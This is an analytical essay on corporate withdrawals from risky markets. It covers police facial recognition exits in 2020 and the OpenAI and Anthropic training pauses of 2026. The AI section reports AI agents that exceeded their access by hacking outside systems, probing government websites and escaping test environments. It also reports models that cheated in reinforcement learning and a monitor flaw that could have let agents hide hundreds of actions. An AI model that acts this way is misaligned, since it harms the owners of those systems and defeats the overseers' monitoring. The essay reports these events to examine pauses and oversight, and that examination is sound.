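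IBM (2020) announced in a letter to five members of Congress that it would discontinue its facial recognition business. The letter dealt mainly with police reform and job training. In it, the company opposed using any vendor's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a "national dialogue" on whether police should use the technology. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that IBM had made it over a period of months, The Express Tribune reported. IBM would keep supporting existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

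Amazon's two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, exempted organizations that look for missing children and trafficking victims, and said the company hoped a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Civil liberties groups, some Amazon employees and some investors had been pressuring the company for two years. Two weeks before the statement, shareholders had rejected several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

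Microsoft tied its promise to legislation rather than a date. Its president, Brad Smith, said responsible companies would not necessarily serve the country or Black Americans by all leaving the market to less scrupulous ones. "We need Congress to act, not just tech companies alone," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

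### How little the companies gave up

Smith said in the same interview that Microsoft did not currently supply facial recognition to any US police department. It was therefore giving up possible future sales. Smith's promise referred only to police departments, and emails that the ACLU released a week later showed that Microsoft had pitched the technology to a federal agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration.

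Amazon had two known police clients. One was the city of Orlando, which tested Rekognition on live video for free. The test ended in July 2019, after 15 months of technical trouble, because the city didn't have the staff to run it. The other, according to *Orlando Weekly*, was the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, where deputies compared photos of suspects with a database of mug shots. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that this cost the county about $700 to set up and then about $7 a month. There may have been other clients. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, said he didn't think the company knew how many police departments used the software, according to ForkLog. But at about $7 a month each, even a thousand departments would have brought in less than $100,000 a year.

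IBM published no figures for its police sales. CNBC reported that its whole facial recognition business did not generate significant revenue.

No one has published reliable market shares, but customer counts from mid-2020 give a fair idea of which companies were major suppliers. Most of these counts come from the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarized in *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*.

| Supplier | Known police customers in mid-2020 |
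|---|---|
| Clearview AI (US) | 2,400 in the US and Canada, some of them on free trials |
| NEC (Japan) | 20 agencies |
| Idemia (France) | New York Police Department, among others |
| Ayonix (Japan), iOmniscient (Australia), Herta (Spain) | A handful of US agencies each |
| Amazon | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 in the US |
| IBM | No published figure |

NEC's count understates its reach, because other companies, such as DataWorks Plus of South Carolina, sold police systems that ran on NEC's algorithms.

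*Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (CNN, 2020) quotes Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the three companies innovators but "not very significant players in the product market". For companies that specialized in facial recognition, he said, it was "their bread and butter". A company can most easily give up a business that matters little to it, but it often has only a small share of that market. DuPont and 3M were exceptions, since each was the largest producer of chemicals that made up little of its revenue, whereas IBM, Amazon and Microsoft supplied almost none of the facial recognition used by police.

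The three companies had the money, engineers and government contracts to become much larger suppliers of facial recognition, and Amazon's prices were extremely low. Their restraint may have limited police use, but police departments still had plenty of vendors to choose from. According to Gartner, more than 80 vendors worldwide already offered the technology in 2019.

### The suppliers that stayed

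NEC, Clearview, Cognitec, Ayonix and iOmniscient confirmed within weeks that they would keep selling to police. Several executives told CNN that their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. Cognitec, a German company, told CNN, however, that it no longer offered software for identifying suspects in the field.

Unlike Rekognition, which compared a face with photographs that the customer supplied, Clearview searched billions of pictures it had copied from social media and other websites without permission. An officer could therefore search for people who had never been arrested. BuzzFeed News obtained data showing that people at 1,803 public agencies had run almost 340,000 searches by February 2020, four months before the withdrawals. Many of these searches were tests, because Clearview offered free trials to almost any officer and encouraged them to try the app on friends and family.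 Police in Alameda, California, kept using it after the city banned facial recognition in December 2019.

Clearview later told the BBC that US police had used it for nearly a million searches by March 2023, but the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police* notes that police have not confirmed the figure. The total reached two million by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. If these figures are comparable with the leaked ones, searches rose from an average of about 18,000 a month in the three years after February 2020 to about 67,000 a month over the next 15 months.

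Clearview did not grow by taking over the market the three companies left. It already had far more police users than they did, and none of them sold a database like its own. It was also cheap enough to spread even if they had stayed. In early 2020 a Florida sheriff's office paid $10,000 for six one-year licenses, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Volusia County Sheriff's Office*.

Federal agencies have since become important customers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $224,000 contract with Clearview in August 2020, two months after the withdrawals. ICE's September 2025 contract was worth $9.2 million and covered a database of more than 50 billion images, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Customs and Border Protection signed a smaller contract in February 2026, and the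 Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview that year to look for missing people (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). NEC supplies the technology behind Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to scan people's faces in the street.

### What the three companies sold later

In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British government, which would let police and immigration officers match faces as well as fingerprints. *The Verge* and the newsroom Liberty Investigates revealed the deal that August. IBM replied that it still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the system would not be used for mass surveillance. The contract was consistent with the wording of IBM's 2020 letter, since a system built for one customer is not a general-purpose product, but few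 readers of the letter would have expected IBM to build a face-matching system for police.

Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 without explaining why. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and video. Amazon said this didn't break its promise, because the software has many functions that don't involve faces. The FBI wouldn't say which functions it could use.

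Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* also reports Amazon's statement that the moratorium covered only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations. The original announcement had referred to "police use". Computer Weekly found the narrower wording in archived copies of Amazon's terms of service from June 26, 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. In Britain, a former employee has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's facial recognition to police there. Amazon says it has kept its moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

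In 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition service, and it withdrew features meant to infer emotion or gender. In 2024 it barred US police departments from using the OpenAI models on its cloud for facial recognition. Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft set as its condition for returning to the police market.

Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, ruled out facial recognition in 2019, a year before the others, citing ethical concerns and biased algorithms. In December 2025 it began testing cameras in Edmonton, Canada, that check faces against a police watch list of about 7,000 people.

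### The laws before and after

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley and several other cities in Massachusetts and California followed before the end of the year. Boston's council voted for a ban on June 24, 2020, sixteen days after IBM's letter, but it had been considering one before IBM acted. That September, Portland, Oregon, passed a ban that also covered private businesses. Minneapolis and King County, which includes Seattle, passed bans in 2021.

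State laws were usually weaker, and some didn't last. Vermont banned nearly all police use in October 2020, and Maine limited it to serious crimes and a few other purposes in 2021. Massachusetts began requiring a court order for most searches. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission, but a year later it replaced that rule with one that allowed many uses. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022. New Orleans partly reversed its ban the same year, when violent crime was high. Even so, about 15 states had some limit on police use by the end of 2024.

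It's hard to show that the withdrawals influenced any of these laws. Campaigners in late 2020 and 2021 could point out that even Amazon didn't trust police with its software, which may have helped them. But the campaign for local bans was already succeeding, and the protests and the first publicly known wrongful arrest gave legislators stronger reasons to act.

Microsoft had more influence through lobbying than through its withdrawal. In March 2020, three months before Smith's announcement, Washington State passed a facial recognition law sponsored by a state senator who worked for Microsoft. The law requires people to review important decisions based on facial recognition, and generally requires police to get a warrant for continuous surveillance. Many civil liberties groups wanted a ban instead. Microsoft had a commercial interest in such rules, since a national version would have let it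 start selling to police.

The withdrawals had no visible effect in Congress. At least a dozen bills that touched on facial recognition were pending in June 2020, and The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) reflected a common hope. Later that month, Democrats introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology and to withhold some federal money from states and cities that kept using it. Neither that bill nor later versions reached a vote. IBM urged Congress to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which would have restricted facial recognition on federal officers' body cameras. The House passed it twice, but the Senate did not.

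The companies' withdrawal gave legislators little new evidence. DuPont's exit from CFCs had suggested that substitutes were on the way, but Microsoft and Amazon could not show that police could manage without facial recognition, because hardly any police had depended on their products. The withdrawal also did nothing to reduce opposition from the suppliers that a ban would have hurt.

The European Union went further than Congress. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use. Police can still run facial recognition on recorded footage, under looser rules. The act also bans building facial recognition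 databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database. The American withdrawals probably had little to do with this either, since a draft leaked in January 2020 showed that EU officials were already considering a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places.

The law that restricted Clearview most in the United States was a 2008 Illinois statute that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data. The ACLU sued Clearview under that law in May 2020. In a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide and to stop selling to police in Illinois for five years.

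### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Michigan's state police had matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image from a shop's security camera, using a system that ran two algorithms, one of them from NEC. The case became public on June 24, two weeks after Amazon's announcement. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

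By June 2026 there had been more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that a Tennessee woman spent about six months in jail after US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025, and that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested a man after a casino's own system matched his face. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project have joined his case.

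Without a federal statute, judges are beginning to set limits case by case. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective could not claim immunity at this stage. According to the complaint, the police department's own policy already treated a match as only a lead.

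## OpenAI and Anthropic pause or delay training in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, paused work on the models their whole business depends on, whereas IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had had few police customers to give up. OpenAI halted part of its training in the summer and again from September 20 to October 1. Anthropic also halted some training in the summer, and on November 30 it announced that it had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Both companies kept selling their existing models, and none of their main rivals appears to have stopped training with them.

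### What a lab can pause

A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It works in stages and can stop one while the others continue.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing software, in practice settings called environments, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. This helps turn a text predictor into an agent that can carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. It can also teach the model to cheat if cheating scores well.

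The lab's staff then use the model, often to write code and run experiments for the next one. Researchers call this use of AI to build more capable AI "recursive self-improvement." Finally, the lab releases the model, either to selected partners or to everyone.

A pause at one stage does little to reduce the dangers of another. If a lab holds back a release, it protects the public from misuse of the model, but the model can still cause accidents inside the lab. The lab loses sales but perhaps no time, since its researchers can keep using the model. Pausing reinforcement learning or internal use prevents accidents, because a model can do damage whenever it is running with tools. Delaying pretraining postpones the next generation of models but has no effect on existing ones, and customers may not notice for months. Only a halt to all research would compare with DuPont's exit from CFCs, and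 neither company has tried that.

| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some internal use of models with tools; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests; sales |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments; some cybersecurity tests | Other research; sales |
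| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for software developers |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research; sales of existing models |

### OpenAI's summer halt

The summer and September pauses followed incidents in which agents that the companies were training or testing acted on outside computer systems without authorization, and in some cases broke into them.

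OpenAI's first pause had several parts, so some news reports date it to July and others to August. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. In July, immediately after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers in jobs that could execute code or use internet tools. It soon restored a restricted way of running code and then reviewed the other jobs one at a time.

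On August 7, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, on work with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that new tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, roughly the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

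The third part was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that the pause was under way, but OpenAI had described it in the past tense the day before. OpenAI gave no dates, but if the pause was over by August 18, it began no later than August 4. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, as were many jobs involving Astra.

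Before restarting each job, OpenAI required stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of what the model did. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and no outsider had to agree. DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs also let the company decide for itself what evidence was sufficient.

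OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also reported that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, a figure regulators could use. The estimate is a modest example of the signal about compliance costs in Denicolò's model. A rule requiring such monitoring would be expensive but clearly affordable for a company of OpenAI's size.

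The halt kept Astra off the market only briefly. OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after announcing that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so high. This gives no sign that customers left for competitors because of the pause.

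### OpenAI's second pause

On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. But the immediate cause of the pause was a later incident, on September 20, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from that day to October 1, so it lasted eleven days and began five days before the public announcement.

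This pause was broader than the summer one. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and the use of models with tools, but left ChatGPT and the service for software developers running. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved in the incident and planned to start a new one with more safeguards.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test systems. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. When OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its strongest models, frontier training no longer had internet access.

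OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. The decision to resume therefore still rested mainly on OpenAI's own judgment.

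While training was paused, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in completing tasks, which made unauthorized behavior a greater concern. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by mid-November, and the research group Epoch AI found that it roughly tied with Anthropic's best model. If the two pauses set OpenAI back, the effect was too small to show in its position.

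### Anthropic's first pause

On August 14 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Axios described the companies as publicly diverging, with Anthropic, usually the more cautious, insisting that it had no need to slow down.

Anthropic had in fact paused some of its own training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, it disclosed that after reporting its incidents in late July, it had stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own tests. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.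 The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since pausing training in risky environments is a smaller step than pausing a model's training altogether. But OpenAI and the public could not respond to the pause because they did not know about it.

In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) points out that both companies traced their incidents partly to reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model in 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems to complete its tasks, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models did. The experiment is a good reason to pause training and repair faulty environments, since delaying a release would not repair them. But Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behavior.

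Some of the work had started before the July incidents. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. The same month it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features. Some later news reports presented these transfers as a response to the incidents.

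### The delay of November 30

Anthropic's larger step came on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing that the company would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

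He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but outside forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic had earlier dropped a formal pledge to pause and was not obliged to wait. It could extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers could still use all the current Claude models. Anthropic had released the newest, Claude Fable 5.2, three weeks earlier.

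Amodei announced three other measures. Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that block misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved in recent months, and their new assignments had no end date. These transfers could slow Anthropic's progress for longer than the six-week delay, although some of the work, such as better monitoring, may later help it train models faster.

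The last measure was an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. It is the only one of the four measures aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab can use a significantly more powerful model this way. Anthropic may have started with a short wait because a longer one could give an advantage to rivals that don't wait.

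In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The first reason is an argument about displacement, whereas the third would be a reason to continue even if no rival existed.

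Critics doubted that these steps went far enough. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts an Axios report that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release, but disagreed about whether to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. A lab that pauses releases can still speed up the race if its own researchers keep using a powerful model.

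### What competitors did

Google released models faster than ever. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model family, on October 12, and added a cheap version within a month. On November 10, Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, conceded that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as one of Anthropic's models, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake that model within two or three months. Chinese developers continued too. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that, on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

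The fall releases are not evidence that rivals exploited the pauses, because developing a frontier model takes months and companies had probably decided on most of the releases before OpenAI first paused. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their lead. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But pauses of a few weeks at two companies did not visibly slow the industry. Amodei wrote in September, after the summer pauses, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

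No rival appears to have matched the halts in training or the 14-day wait. OpenAI came closest to responding. On November 30, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI systems can become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. But OpenAI announced no delay of its own, and *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the phrase "imperative to continue building smarter AI" from the same statement.

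OpenAI had been developing the idea for some time, though the timing makes this look like a reply to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed such limits a week earlier. They would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Competitors did copy one of Anthropic's safety measures. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for other companies. Six people from METR received this access in October. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. This fits Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to adopt it. But OpenAI had already brought in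 METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face incident, which weakens the evidence. The measure was also much easier to copy than a pause, because it takes no time away from training.

### The employees' letter and the antitrust suit

Employees of several labs had asked for a collective solution before either company disclosed a pause in training. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published in July. The signers warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Only governments or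 a whole industry could do that, not a single company.

Amodei and Pachocki both signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The incidents explain the August pauses better than the letter does, although some people in the industry credited the letter. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and in August it gave that incident and Astra's abilities as the reasons. The letter may have made the pauses easier to announce.

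OpenAI also risked losing staff. Several senior safety and ethics people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would leave if the company did not pause. A lab that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers may therefore benefit from pausing even if no rival follows.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Altman had reached a similar view about acting together, and discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that he later explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts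 that getting every developer to agree will be difficult.

The law makes agreement harder still. A company can generally cut its own output, but competitors who agree to cut theirs may be forming an illegal cartel. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a joint slowdown. A lab that paused alone would be much harder to sue on these grounds.

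Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that labs could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until the courts or regulators settle the matter, the companies have a legal reason to prefer separate pauses, even though both say coordination would work better.

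### One morning on the stock market

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on November 30, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public when it paused in the summer, so there is no comparable evidence from its pauses.

Monday's opening price reflected everything investors had learned since Friday, so it isn't clear evidence that they approved of the delay. Over the weekend, people in the industry shared rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were probably exaggerated, but an investor who believed them might have bought the shares despite the delay. Amodei's essay also covered staff transfers and proposed legislation, so even without the rumors, it would be hard to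 say which news moved the price.

An event study would not help much, because it needs a record, ideally over several months, of how the share usually moves with the market, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading that same month. New shares also often swing widely, and first reactions can fade quickly, as the rise in 3M's shares did in 2000. The rise in Anthropic's shares makes it less likely that investors saw the delay as a disaster, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a pause of six months or a year.

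### What governments did

The US government had already delayed frontier models before the companies paused their training. Fortune reports that the Trump administration restricted powerful models in the two months before the employees' letter, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays don't count as withdrawals because the government imposed them. They also weaken any claim that the pauses made officials take the danger seriously.

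President Trump nevertheless refused to slow AI development as a whole. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did support part of Anthropic's proposal, advocating what Amodei describes as steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators across the industry. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not limit what either country trains. Nothing suggests that a pause at an American lab prompted the hotline effort.

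Congress had three major proposals before it by December 4, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
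| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to turning the voluntary steps into rules for everyone, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it, the pauses might have helped a little by showing that a leading lab could stop briefly and stay competitive. The incidents would have helped more, because they revealed the danger and also prompted the pauses of the summer and September.

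The companies are lobbying for regulation, and their existing safeguards give them a commercial reason to do so. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. Anthropic's proposed principles include outside testing and embedded evaluators, which it already has. Such rules would cost less for a lab that already complied than for one starting from nothing. Carmakers and refrigerator makers likewise lobbied for standards they could already meet.

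But critics have also accused Anthropic of asking for too little. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already under consideration, partly because the government would have had to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. A company trying only to burden its rivals would probably have asked for stricter terms.

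In Europe, the pauses did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny over the incidents. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month, after they disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. But some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

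## When withdrawal led to regulation and when rivals took the market

The 2026 pauses are too recent to have led to a law. In roughly half of the older cases, the withdrawal helped bring about a binding rule on competitors. In most of the others, competitors carried on with the technology.

| Case | Market share | Substitute and its owner | Could rivals expand? | Did a regulator already have power? | Did the company ask for a binding rule? | Permanent? | Outcome for rivals; law; total hazard |
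|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, match patent, 1911 | Largest US maker | Ready; Diamond's patent | Probably | No, but Congress could tax | Supported one | Yes | Rivals switched; 1912 tax; phosphorus matches ended |
| Ethyl, leaded gasoline, 1925 | All of it | Alcohol and benzol blends; not Ethyl's | No rivals | States and cities only | No | No | No rivals; voluntary rules; hazard later grew enormously |
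| SC Johnson, CFC sprays, 1975 | One of many spray makers | Ready; gases anyone could buy | Yes | Partly | No record of it | Yes | Large brands followed; 1978 US ban; US emissions fell, world output later rose |
| DuPont, CFCs, 1988 | About a quarter of the world | In development; DuPont and a few rivals | No, because of treaty caps | Yes | Yes, worldwide limits | Yes, but slow | Rivals followed; treaty tightened; output fell over 80% |
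| 3M, PFOS, 2000 | 80–90% of the world | Ready within months; 3M and competitors | Little at first | Weak | No | Yes | Chinese output grew; US notice rules, 2009 treaty listing; emissions fell |
| 3M, PFOA, 2000 | DuPont's main supplier | Not in use until about 2009; DuPont | Yes, within 2½ years | Weak | No | Yes | DuPont replaced 3M; voluntary program, much later treaty listing; emissions probably fell |
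| Unilever, microbeads, 2012 | A leading brand owner | Ready; nobody's | Yes | New laws needed | Its industry backed a weak one | Yes | Large rivals followed; state bans, then 2015 federal ban; ended in US scrubs |
| CVS, cigarettes, 2014 | Small | None for most smokers | Yes | States and cities | Only indirectly | Yes | Rivals took most sales; some state bans; little change |
| Uber, 2018, and Cruise, 2023, driverless cars | Two of a few leaders | Not applicable | Yes | Mostly states | No | Meant to be temporary, but both left | Waymo grew; few new rules; unclear |
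| Juul, flavored pods, 2018–19 | About 75% of US e-cigarettes | Other flavors; Juul and rivals | Yes | Yes | No record of it | In practice | Disposables grew; 2020 rule left them out; teenage vaping fell for several reasons |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition, 2020 | Almost none | None | Yes | States and cities | Yes | Terms varied | Rivals carried on; no federal law; use grew |
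| 3M, all PFAS, 2022 | Not published | None for many industrial uses | Yes | Yes, and growing | No | Yes | Others kept producing; bans already coming; too early |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, training, 2026 | Two leading labs | None | Yes | More in Europe than in the US | Yes | No | Rivals continued; bills pending; too early |

### Market share and rivals' capacity

A large market share usually made a withdrawal matter more. 3M made most of the world's PFOS-related chemicals, and its small competitors never came close to replacing its output. CVS sold few of the country's cigarettes, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had hardly any police customers, so their withdrawals took little off the market. The main exception is Juul, which had three-quarters of US e-cigarette sales. When it withdrew flavored products, teenagers still found others.

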